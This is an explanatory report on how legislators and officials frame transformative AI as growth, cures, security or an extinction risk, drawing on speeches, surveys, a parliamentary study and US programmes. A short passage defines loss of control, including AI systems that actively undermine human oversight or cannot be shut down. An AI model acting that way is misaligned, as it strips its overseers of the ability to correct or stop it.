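# How policymakers understand transformative AI: as profit, cure, national security or a threat to human survival

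## What transformative AI is and how officials' views of it are studied

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Legislators and executive officials describe it mainly as a source of growth and profit, a means of curing disease, a matter of national security, or a danger to human survival. Many use more than one of these descriptions, sometimes in the same speech. Researchers have only recently begun to gather evidence on how common each description is, where officials pick it up, and whether it affects the laws they pass.

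The public debate effectively began in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed. At least two politicians also signed, Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president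 of Estonia, and, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, the California congressman Ted Lieu.

### The terms

The comparison with the industrial revolution goes back to a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky, who was then working in philanthropy. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares it with three other definitions and finds all four somewhat ambiguous, since nobody has settled what would count as "comparable". Karnofsky also defines transformative AI by its effects, so a system that only did biology could qualify if it changed enough lives, and an official cannot check whether a new model is transformative until the change has begun.

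Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. This definition is based on ability, but people differ widely on how much ability is required. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by a research organisation that tests AI models, collects several definitions. In 1997 the physicist Mark Gubrud, writing about international security, described systems that could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind proposed five levels in 2023 and placed the chatbots of that time at the lowest, "Emerging". Other definitions use an economic threshold, either $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10 percent. A later proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Bengio and others, described in the Center for AI Safety's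 *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, uses a well-educated adult as the standard.

Four US senators who led a bipartisan working group on AI in 2024 wrote that there was no widespread agreement on what AGI means or on the threshold for achieving it, and they asked congressional committees to work out a better definition. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) reprints the passage.

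Policymakers can mean different things by AGI. In a House of Lords debate on 3 February 2026, one peer glossed it as "the singularity", which usually refers to a point at which machine intelligence runs away from human understanding. He said most experts expect it between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", according to the official record reproduced by Westminster Brief (2026). Less than two months earlier, the US Congress had enacted a defence act with a section on an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, made up of senior Pentagon officials. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) lists among the committee's duties assessing how far rivals have got towards "AGI capabilities" and reporting to Congress by 31 January 2027. For that assessment, AGI is a set of abilities that a competitor can approach gradually. If asked whether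 AGI will exist by 2035, the peer and a Pentagon official on the committee may well give opposite answers while expecting the same machines. Tech Policy Press warned policymakers that pretending everyone shares a definition can distort the discussion before it begins.

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields. The word gained a second meaning in Washington on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the new term to everything the existing statute calls artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that the statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals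 that people set. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. Trump said he wanted the change because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, adds that the president's science adviser had until late November 2026 to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could adopt. An American official who spoke of superintelligence that autumn might therefore have meant either AI that surpasses all of humanity or ordinary software, such as a chatbot on a government website.

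An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. METR describes a range of such situations. At one end, people gradually choose to give up oversight, and at the other, systems actively undermine it. Officials often mention existential risk and loss of control together, but either can occur without the other. People could lose control of a system that does only limited damage, and terrorists could, in principle, cause a global catastrophe with an AI that obeyed them throughout.

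### Frames

A frame is a way of describing an issue that defines the problem or promise and so suggests a response. Suppose a company finishes a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The model can write software, propose molecules for new drugs, find flaws in computer networks and work for days without supervision. Four officials read the same technical summary of the model.

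| View | What the model is | What government should do |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | A product that lets firms do more work at lower cost | Approve data centres faster and keep rules light; in the United States, pass a state-law moratorium, a proposed federal bar on states passing or enforcing their own AI laws |
| Cure | A research tool that shortens the search for treatments | Pay for scientists' computing time, open health data to researchers, speed up clinical trials |
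| Security | A strategic asset that rivals could steal and attackers could misuse | Restrict chip exports, buy the model for the armed forces, test it for hacking and weapons skills |
| Survival | A step towards systems that people may be unable to shut down | License developers, require independent safety tests before release, negotiate limits with other states |

All four officials could be right, and they differ in which fact about the model they put first. The biological skill that helps a hospital laboratory could also help someone make a weapon, as METR says of this kind of research generally.

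The table's middle column lists diagnostic frames, which present AI as a threat or an opportunity, and its right-hand column lists response frames, which describe what government should do about AI. The distinction comes from the sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) applies it to debates in 33 parliaments about AI and work.

Officials' views of the danger should be studied separately from the remedies they support, because people who agree on the danger often disagree on the remedy. Roll Call reported that in 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues wanted a federal body to enforce safeguards on the largest models. It also reported that Lieu, who shared their worry about existential risk, was working with a colleague on a much narrower rule requiring a human to take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Officials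 can also support the same remedy for different reasons. One who fears hackers and one who fears loss of control can both vote for testing before release, but want the testers to look for different things.

The statement of May 2023 ranks the risk but says little about what anyone should do, which presumably made it easier to sign. An open letter two months earlier, which Elon Musk and many others signed, had specifically asked for a pause in AI development. The Los Angeles Times (2023) compared the two.

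### What it means for an official to be aware

An official may have heard of AGI without thinking it plausible, think it plausible without saying so in public, or say so without acting on it. Commentators often claim that politicians are waking up to AGI, or that they are still asleep, but these claims do not distinguish between awareness, belief, public statements and action.

Having heard of AGI is the most basic level of awareness. TIME wrote in 2024 that policymakers in Washington had mostly dismissed AGI as marketing hype or a vague metaphor. If a survey had measured only whether they recognised the term, they would still have counted as aware. TIME was reporting on a Senate hearing that seemed to have led some of them to take AGI more seriously, and Senator Josh Hawley remarked that the witnesses had worked inside AI companies.

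Plausibility is harder to measure because people use the word for very different odds. In a 2024 remark quoted by Wasil and Durgin, Representative Don Beyer argued that a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity would be too large to ignore. A colleague who agreed with him about the odds could still tell a pollster that the scenario was implausible, and unless the survey asked for a number, the two would appear to disagree.

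What officials say about AI can also differ from what they believe. The preamble to the extinction statement acknowledged that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported, and the organisers hoped a short text would make it easier. Elected politicians have more reason than most to avoid sounding irrational. But officials can also express more concern than they feel. When the executives signed the statement, the Los Angeles Times asked whether their warning was a marketing ploy, and one can similarly ask whether a senator is voicing alarm because alarming hearings get on television.

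Action is the most visible of the four but a poor guide to belief. Romney wanted restrictions on uses of AI that could have existential consequences, but said in the same interview that a law was unlikely that year because Congress moves "as slow as molasses". An official may also be sure that loss of control is possible but work on housing instead, because the issue has low salience, meaning that officials pay it little attention compared with other issues. Conversely, members of Congress can vote for legislation on AGI without having thought about AGI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold call the annual defence act one of the few "must-pass" bills, and the act that created the Pentagon's steering committee contained nearly two dozen AI provisions alongside the rest of the year's defence policy, so a vote for it is little evidence of a view on AGI.

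### Four kinds of evidence

Surveys come closest to showing what officials privately believe. A researcher can ask everyone the same questions, promise confidentiality, and ask separately whether respondents have heard of AGI, how likely they think it is and what they would support. The main weakness is who replies. Officials interested in AI are more likely to respond, which makes the whole group look better informed than it is, and in a busy office a junior aide may fill in the form. Samples also tend to be small, and if the questionnaire doesn't define "AGI", respondents may have different things in mind when they answer.

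Studies that code speeches and hearings avoid non-response, because the record covers everyone who spoke. Researchers search transcripts for words connected with AI, discard the irrelevant hits, and sort the rest by how they frame AI. People used to do the sorting by hand, but Chueri and Törnberg had an AI model do it and compared a sample of its decisions with those of human coders. Their study covers only parliaments with usable transcripts and only speeches in the main chamber, so it misses committee work. A more serious problem is that politicians speak for an audience and may not say what they believe. Parties also influence who speaks, ministers defend the government's programme, and committee leaders have a large say in which witnesses appear at hearings. Transcripts therefore probably over-represent views that are safe to express to voters, such as enthusiasm for jobs and growth,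 and under-represent fear of extinction.

Counts of public statements draw on a wider range of material, including interviews, open letters and social media posts, and tend to err the other way. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements by American and Chinese leaders that acknowledged extreme risks from AI. They say that their search was not systematic and that they saw nothing officials said in private. Such a collection can show that some influential people hold a view, but not how common the view is, because nobody has counted the officials who said nothing or dismissed it.

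In the United States, a change in official terminology has made keyword counts a less reliable measure of policymakers' views. The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* advised companies that a federal document with no mention of "artificial intelligence" may be using the new term instead. For researchers, this means that federal agencies' use of "super intelligence" could rise sharply after September 2026, and their use of "artificial intelligence" could fall, without any change in officials' views.

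The remaining evidence comes from reports by advocates and policy experts who brief lawmakers and hear what officials say in private, which transcripts don't record. In September 2025, for instance, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, brought policymakers and experts together in the US Capitol to discuss how government should understand AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) is the organisers' own account. People who accept such invitations are probably more worried, or at least more curious, than those who decline, and legislators who seem to agree with a guest may only be polite.

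Briefers also have an interest in showing that briefing works. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a list of AI policy "wins" in the defence act and credited itself with helping one provision survive when the House and Senate reconciled their versions of the bill. That may be true, but an outsider would need the negotiators' account of why they kept the provision to confirm it, and they do most of that bargaining in private.

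## AI as a source of growth, profit and jobs

Officials who see AI mainly in economic terms expect it to let each worker produce more. They expect higher output to raise wages, profits and tax receipts, with most of the gain going to the countries that build and adopt AI first. They worry that governments will drive away investment before any of this happens.

The US vice-president, JD Vance, made probably the best-known statement of this view at an international summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. An earlier summit in the series had been about AI safety. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

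### Productivity, tax and investment

The American government expects growth to come from using AI as well as from inventing it. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) says slow adoption, more than any shortage of good models, is holding the economy back. It singles out large, established organisations as slow adopters, particularly in healthcare. It proposes test sites where companies could try AI tools quickly and share the results, and asks for measurements of how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as farming and energy. That request suggests the government did not yet have good figures.

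Such documents usually leave tax revenue implicit. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, came closest to mentioning it in January 2025, when he wrote that AI would drive the growth on which "the performance of our public services" depends. He was introducing *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which he had commissioned from the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. Clifford wrote that it was hard to imagine how Britain could achieve the highest sustained growth in the G7 without AI.

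The British case relies on an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year, worth as much as £47 billion a year on average over a decade, as the accountancy body AIA (2025) reported. Ten years of gains at that rate would leave output per worker about 16 percent higher than otherwise. The IMF's estimate is an upper limit and assumes that the country fully embraces AI.

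The UK government (2025) accepted all 50 of Clifford's recommendations and announced that technology firms had pledged to invest £14 billion and create 13,250 jobs. That is roughly £1 million per job, so if AI is to create jobs on a large scale, most of them will have to come from the firms that use the technology.

Clifford also wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with national champions at critical points in the supply chain, so that the country would share in the profits and have some influence over how companies build and govern advanced systems. He defended the plan as an "asymmetric bet", judging it riskier to invest too little than too much. If progress slows, he argued, Britain will still benefit from today's models and from better infrastructure and skills. If progress continues, others may decide the future of science and work in a country without a stake in advanced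 AI.

Whether the bet is worth making depends on which losses one counts. Clifford weighed wasted money against missed growth. Someone who adds even a small chance of catastrophe, as Representative Beyer did, can use the same reasoning to argue for caution.

Some governments outside the West make a similar economic case. Chueri and Törnberg report that Singapore has made AI adoption central to its economic and workforce strategy. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-hosted the Paris summit. Vance credited him with a point about work, then said that AI would make people more productive and never replace them.

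### The cost of regulating early

Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. Adamson and Madhani (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, called the speech a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

Vance argued that heavy rules would deter people from taking the risks that new industries need. This effect is easy to overlook because nobody can count the companies that never started. He gave the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, as an example. He said that smaller firms face endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some have blocked European users. A large company can spread the same costs over far more customers, so rules meant to restrain the industry may protect its leading companies.

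He added that the companies most eager for safety regulation are often already ahead, and that officials should ask whom a proposed rule would benefit. The question is reasonable, but officials cannot learn from the answer whether the risk is real. They could also ask it of industry witnesses who want light rules.

Based on this thinking, the White House recommended that agencies find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It also recommended that they limit the AI funding that goes to states whose own AI rules might make the money less effective, which is a milder measure than a moratorium on state AI laws. It said the federal government should not stop states from passing "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation.

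But the White House's own explanation of slow adoption complicates the case for light rules. The causes it listed included distrust of the technology, complex regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governance and managing risk. If hospitals hold back partly because nobody has told them what counts as safe use, some new standards would speed up growth. Vance himself asked for international rules that foster AI instead of strangling it. Officials who favour growth can therefore disagree about which rules help, even if they agree that Europe has too many.

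### How parliaments talk about AI and work

Vance, Kyle and Clifford were all making a case for AI. We need a much larger sample to see how common their view is among legislators. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, excluding procedural remarks.

They first searched broadly, using dictionaries of AI and automation terms in many languages, because they could not recover a speech that this search missed. It found 19,411 speeches. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to analyze these in the original languages and select the 5,317 that connected AI with work. Some discussed jobs, wages or workplace monitoring directly, while others made a looser connection, for example by discussing productivity.

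The model also labelled each speech's diagnostic frame, as threat or opportunity, and its response frame, for which there were four options:

- **Enablement and investment:** infrastructure, help for firms that adopt AI, public AI strategies
- **Regulation and restriction:** safeguards, a say for workers, bans, taxes on robots
- **Training:** reskilling, education
- **Compensation:** unemployment benefits, shorter working hours, basic income

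A speech could have up to two labels of each kind. The model had no information about the speaker's party, whether that party was in government, or what the researchers expected to find.

Chueri and Törnberg checked the model's labels against human coding. On 538 speeches, the model agreed with the lead human coder 97.8 percent of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.947. For the frames, they used micro-F1, which penalises both missing and wrong labels and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.893 on threat and opportunity and 0.878 on responses. A second person coded 190 deliberately difficult speeches. Agreement on relevance fell to 85.8 percent, with a kappa of 0.679, but the frame scores fell less, to 0.891 and 0.828. The labels are therefore reliable enough for broad comparisons,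 although we can learn little from these checks about speeches that the original search missed.

Speeches about AI and work are still rare. The speeches that the search found rose from 1.06 percent of the total in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026, and the proportion of them about work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Multiplying these figures shows that the share of all speeches about AI and work roughly tripled, from about 0.2 percent to 0.6 percent.

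Most of the responses that speakers proposed were meant to promote AI. Enablement and investment made up 55.2 percent of the responses mentioned, regulation and restriction 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent and compensation 2.3 percent. These are shares of mentions, so they do not show what percentage of legislators want faster adoption.

The regulation category also contained less opposition to AI than its name suggests. Its largest topic, at 36.1 percent, was copyright and the protection of creative work and the media, and another 23.7 percent concerned regulation compatible with innovation. The enablement category included a lot of public investment, which left-wing parties can support as easily as right-wing ones.

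The parties differed more over what AI means for workers than over how often they discussed it.

| Party family | What AI means for work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about nine speeches in ten, opportunity in fewer than a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Green | More often a threat than an opportunity | Regulation and enablement about equally |
| Social democratic | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement, ahead of regulation |
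| Liberal, Christian democratic, conservative and radical right | Opportunity in 80 to 86 percent of speeches, threat in about a third | Enablement |

The percentages cover speeches with a clear diagnosis, and one speech can present AI as both a threat and an opportunity. They come from a statistical model that adjusts for year, country and individual party. Without that adjustment, a party family could look pessimistic only because many of its speeches came from countries such as Spain or Chile, where speakers were generally more worried. Speakers in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany leaned strongly towards presenting AI as an opportunity.

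Radical right politicians talked about AI much like mainstream conservatives, even though earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support radical right parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that national competition and the danger of falling behind fit the radical right's usual themes better than workplace regulation does.

Being in government also matters, though less than ideology. After adjusting for party family, country and year, the researchers found that governing parties were somewhat more likely to present AI as an opportunity and to favour enablement, while opposition parties leaned more towards presenting it as a threat and favouring regulation. The two groups differed little on training. The British plan, which a centre-left government commissioned, fits this pattern. The gap may arise because ministers have to answer for growth and public services,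 but the study cannot show that taking office changes anyone's views.

All these results concern work, because Chueri and Törnberg set aside about 14,000 of the speeches their search found, including many that discussed AI in other contexts. A speech about human extinction would have been excluded unless it also mentioned jobs or the economy. The study therefore cannot show how many parliamentarians worry about catastrophic risk, or whether those who praise AI's effect on productivity also fear losing control of it. It also does not measure what parliaments enacted.

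### Job loss

Displacement and income insecurity made up 53.1 percent of the threat content in the parliamentary speeches. Another 19.5 percent concerned employers' control over workers, 14.8 percent the danger of falling behind other economies in AI, and 12.5 percent a lack of skills. Warnings about falling behind are arguments for growth, so a speaker who calls AI a threat may want more AI. The topic shares are rougher than the totals for threat and opportunity, because Chueri and Törnberg used software to group summaries of similar speeches and then named the groups after reading examples.

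On 6 October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff on the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee, where he leads the minority, published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*. They estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. To get this figure, they asked ChatGPT to analyse the federal government's job descriptions for the whole economy and predict which tasks machines could perform. The answers implied the loss of 89 percent of fast-food and counter jobs, 64 percent of accountants' jobs and 47 percent of truck drivers' jobs.

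The Senate HELP Committee minority staff acknowledged that nobody knows what will happen and that their analysis had all of ChatGPT's limitations. The analysis is weak evidence for a forecast, because a chatbot's opinion that a machine could do a task doesn't show that the machine exists, that it costs less than a worker, or that an employer would abolish the job instead of changing it. About 160 million people work in the United States, so the estimate amounts to well over half of all jobs, including those of 1.3 million registered nurses.

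The staff made a stronger argument about who would benefit. They wrote that since 1973 American productivity has risen by 150 percent and corporate profits by more than 370 percent, while the average worker's real wages have fallen by nearly $30 a week. The wage series covers only production and non-supervisory workers and leaves out benefits, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks. Still, Sanders can accept all the productivity growth Vance promises and doubt that workers will benefit from it. Vance said he expected higher wages and better benefits through training, immigration policy and a voice for workers in federal decisions, none of which requires employers to share the gains.

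The staff also explained why AI might differ from earlier automation. People who lost jobs to machines could, at least in principle, move into new kinds of work. But retraining a factory worker as a programmer doesn't help if AI replaces programmers too.

Senator Bernie Sanders's remedies include a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a tax on robots, and a requirement that large companies give workers at least 20 percent of their stock. Chueri and Törnberg would count the shorter week as compensation, the response that parliamentarians hardly ever mention. Sanders also looked for an audience beyond the left, publishing an op-ed in Fox News on the morning of the report's release, according to his office's *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*. A few months later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez went further and proposed a federal moratorium on new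 AI data centres.

Policymakers disagree less about retraining. Representative Foushee's office (2025) called it an urgent need in a report on AI and jobs, and the White House proposed pilot projects to retrain workers quickly. In the parliamentary study, most party families mentioned training at similar rates. Politicians can present retraining as a way to prepare for faster AI adoption or to protect workers from it. But if AI also takes the jobs people retrain for, retraining will do little for those who need it most.

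### Ordinary gains or a transformed economy

Officials who promise growth often talk as if AI will transform the economy. Vance compared AI with the steam engine and Bessemer steel. The White House promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". Taken literally, these claims describe transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense.

Their policies and predictions are more modest. The White House wanted employers to be able to pay for AI training tax-free, and asked statistical agencies to study job creation and displacement. Vance said that AI's most immediate uses in law, medicine and manufacturing almost all supplement human work. But the industrial revolution replaced a great deal of human labour, and a system that matched people at most cognitive work could presumably replace much of the rest. An official who rules out replacement is probably thinking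 of very good software rather than such a system. The IMF's estimate for Britain also suggests a more limited technology. An extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year would be valuable, but it is far below the 10 percent world growth that one definition of AGI requires.

Some officials allow for a larger change. The White House proposed a research hub that would plan for a range of possible effects on workers, and Clifford designed his bet to pay off whether AI progress slowed or continued. Most parliamentarians seem to have a more ordinary change in mind, since they talk about investment, adoption and skills. If many of them expected work to disappear, compensation would probably come up more often than 2.3 percent of the time, though politicians may also avoid remedies that sound expensive or defeatist.

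Of all these officials, Sanders takes the idea of a transformed economy most literally. His staff wrote that AI could reshape the economy in less than a decade, whereas the industrial revolution took more than a century. They added that software engineers are now creating their own replacements, which could then create further replacements. The staff were worried about jobs, but people who fear losing control of AI describe much the same process.

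## AI as a way to cure disease and speed up science

Many officials who promise growth from AI also promise cures. They tend to do so when announcing an investment, signing an order or opening a speech about something else.

### When officials promise cures

On 21 January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a company that planned to invest $500 billion in American AI data centres. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment firm SoftBank stood beside him. Trump talked about 100,000 jobs and keeping the technology from China. Ellison was the first to mention medicine, and Altman spoke only about building AGI in the United States and the jobs it would create.

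Trump then asked Altman about cancer, according to the transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (Trump, 2025). Altman, who had raised curing cancer in Senate testimony in 2023, said that "we will see diseases get cured at an unprecedented rate". Ellison said AI would spot fragments of a tumour in a blood sample, doctors would sequence the tumour's genes, and robots would make a vaccine for that one patient in about 48 hours. Trump had promised emergency declarations to speed up construction before anyone mentioned a disease, so cancer was an extra reason to welcome a project he already supported. PBS reported that builders had started work by then.

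Eight months later, on 30 September 2025, Trump signed the order *Unlocking Cures for Pediatric Cancer with Artificial Intelligence*. In it he called AI an opportunity to reverse the rise in childhood cancer "more quickly" and complained that healthcare systems can be slow to adopt innovations. He asked officials to combine patient data from many sources, predict how patients would respond to treatment, and choose participants for clinical trials more effectively. At the signing he said, "We're going to defeat childhood cancer once and for all," according to Denver7's *Trump signs order to unleash AI on pediatric cancer treatment*.

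The order specifies no new sum and directs agencies to find more money in existing federal funds. Reuters reported in *Trump executive order aims to use AI to boost childhood cancer research* (2025) that a White House official put the increase at $50 million in research grants. The private investment Trump announced for Stargate was ten thousand times larger.

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 to speed up research of all kinds using AI and the government's scientific data. The Department of Energy leads it. In the founding order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump described a "race for global technology dominance" and compared the effort with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He listed biotechnology among six priority fields but did not mention any disease.

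Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has compared Genesis with the expansion of American science after the Second World War. The historian Patrick McCray read Roosevelt's and Trump's letters of instruction to their science advisers and found that Roosevelt explicitly wanted a war against disease, while the current administration puts more emphasis on getting ahead, as Riddle (2026) reported in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*.

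Health became more prominent in July 2026, when the US health department joined Genesis. It set challenges on childhood cancer, drug discovery and the causes of chronic disease, according to EIN Presswire's *HHS joins AI initiative on scientific research; OSTP releases AI report*.

In Britain, politicians also talk about AI as a way to run hospitals better. In a House of Commons debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed said that AI could read scans in seconds, ease paperwork and help shorten waiting lists. The minister who replied, Kanishka Narayan, said the government was investing in AI to develop "new drugs, cures and treatments". He also agreed to look into how chatbots could prioritise advice from the National Health Service (NHS).

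### The argument that delay costs lives

If AI will lead to cures, people will die each year whom earlier cures could have saved. Jay Bhattacharya directs the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main medical research agency. In July 2026 he said that patients with cancer, chronic disease and rare conditions "cannot afford to wait decades" for discoveries to reach them. The quote is from a White House release, which EIN Presswire published as *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

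Someone can agree with Bhattacharya's argument for faster medical research without wanting companies to build more capable general models sooner. His argument supports building them sooner only if those models would find cures that existing tools would miss, and if a shortage of ideas is what holds medicine back.

The second assumption is only partly true. A new drug needs a biological target, a molecule that acts on it, laboratory tests and then trials in people. Trials take years, partly because researchers must wait to see whether patients get better. Suppose discovery takes five years and trials take seven. If AI halved the discovery time, the drug would arrive after nine and a half years instead of twelve, and even instant discovery would leave seven years of trials. AI could also shorten the trials, for example by finding suitable patients faster, a use Trump listed in the childhood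 cancer order, but that mostly requires good records and modest software.

Policymakers also have to weigh the harm of delaying AI against the benefits of delay. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, postponing it by a year would mean roughly 6 million more deaths. If the extra year of safety work lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand, the probability that Representative Beyer thought too large to ignore, it would save about 8 million lives in expectation, given a world population of about 8 billion. These figures are so close that a slightly different guess about either would reverse the answer. The comparison also leaves out future generations, which would favour caution, and illness that doesn't kill, which would favour speed.

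Officials who believe that people die because of delay should also worry about delay caused by cuts to research grants. Riddle reported that the Trump administration had terminated or frozen thousands of grants that it said did not match its priorities. Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, learned in January 2026 that the programme that funded a grant he was trying to renew was ending. He later won money from the Genesis Mission because his laboratory already used AI to design genomes, which could lead to new medicines. Biologists whose work doesn't involve AI did not have that option. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, the energy under-secretary who runs Genesis, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

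### The argument that specialised systems are enough

Other politicians use the same medical benefits to argue for restricting AI. In the December 2025 debate, Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru praised what narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular kind of task, had already achieved. He also called for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence until people can understand and control it. A country can support this prohibition and still keep the cures if they come from narrow systems.

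The linguist Emily Bender, as summarised in Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), objects when people cite the benefits of well-defined tools to justify building AGI, because this gives the pursuit of AGI credit it hasn't earned. Something like this happened at the Stargate announcement. Ellison described software that would help doctors learn from one another's patient records. Son agreed that this would help people, then said a few sentences later that AGI was coming very soon and that superintelligence would follow and solve problems nobody had imagined solving.

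The best evidence for Lake's position is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Mohamed told MPs that work that once took years in a laboratory now takes hours, and that knowing a protein's structure is often crucial to developing a new treatment. AlphaFold can't write software or pursue a goal in the outside world, so it doesn't raise the concern that people might be unable to shut it down.

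Predicting a protein's shape is a well-defined problem, and designing a molecule to fit it is fairly well defined. Working out which protein matters in a disease that nobody understands is much less so. Researchers have to combine evidence from genetics, animal studies and patients, decide which results to distrust, and choose the next experiment. Specialised tools are enough only if people can keep doing this broader reasoning themselves at an acceptable pace. If that reasoning is the main obstacle, a more general system might find cures decades sooner than human researchers with specialised tools would.

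Trump's Genesis order calls for both scientific models specialised by field and AI agents that test new hypotheses and automate research. Such agents are more general than AlphaFold but could still fall far short of superintelligence. Lake could therefore drop his claim that all medical benefits come from narrow systems and still support a ban on superintelligence, since the ban would leave research agents legal. He would still have to accept that a ban might delay some cures, and decide what to do if companies improved research agents until they approached superintelligence.

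The line would also need careful wording. In October 2026, after Trump changed the government's terminology, NIH (2026) described its planned models of how cells respond to disease as "Super Intelligence". The subtitle of the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) refers to "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". A ban that used the term this way would cover the tools Lake wants to keep.

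General systems can also harm health. Danny Chambers, a Liberal Democrat, said in the same debate that one in three British adults had turned to chatbots for mental health advice, partly because of long waiting lists. He said some chatbots had told people with eating disorders how to lose more weight. His example supports regulating each medical use separately, but it offers little evidence about whether more general systems will find cures.

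### Results by late 2026

Officials often mention existing tools and hoped-for cures together. The claims they cited or heard had very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Claim | Who made it | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds protein structures in hours instead of years | Mohamed | Demonstrated, though a structure is only a starting point for a treatment |
| AI has designed drugs for fibrosis and some cancers | Mohamed | Candidates had reached human trials, which most candidates fail |
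| Robots will make a personal cancer vaccine in about 48 hours | Ellison | A forecast about manufacturing, which leaves open whether the vaccine works |
| Models of human cells will bring much faster medical breakthroughs | Nicole Kleinstreuer, an NIH deputy director | A forecast; NIH and its partners were still preparing data to train the models |
| AI will double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade | Gil | A target with nine years to run |

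Kleinstreuer's forecast depends on data that do not yet exist. Training the models requires measurements from many more cell types, under many more conditions, than scientists have studied so far, according to *NIH Launches Bio Genesis Mission to Build SI-Ready Data for Predictive Models* (2026).

After a year, Gil could report mostly activity. He said that Genesis had received more than 5,000 proposals, started 297 projects and secured $2.5 billion in computing and technology from its partners. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, he and two laboratory directors declined to define success by any single outcome. That is sensible for a programme that covers everything from fusion to biology, but it makes failure hard to show later. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* covers the new computing platform, the awards and the work on datasets,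 but mentions no medical result.

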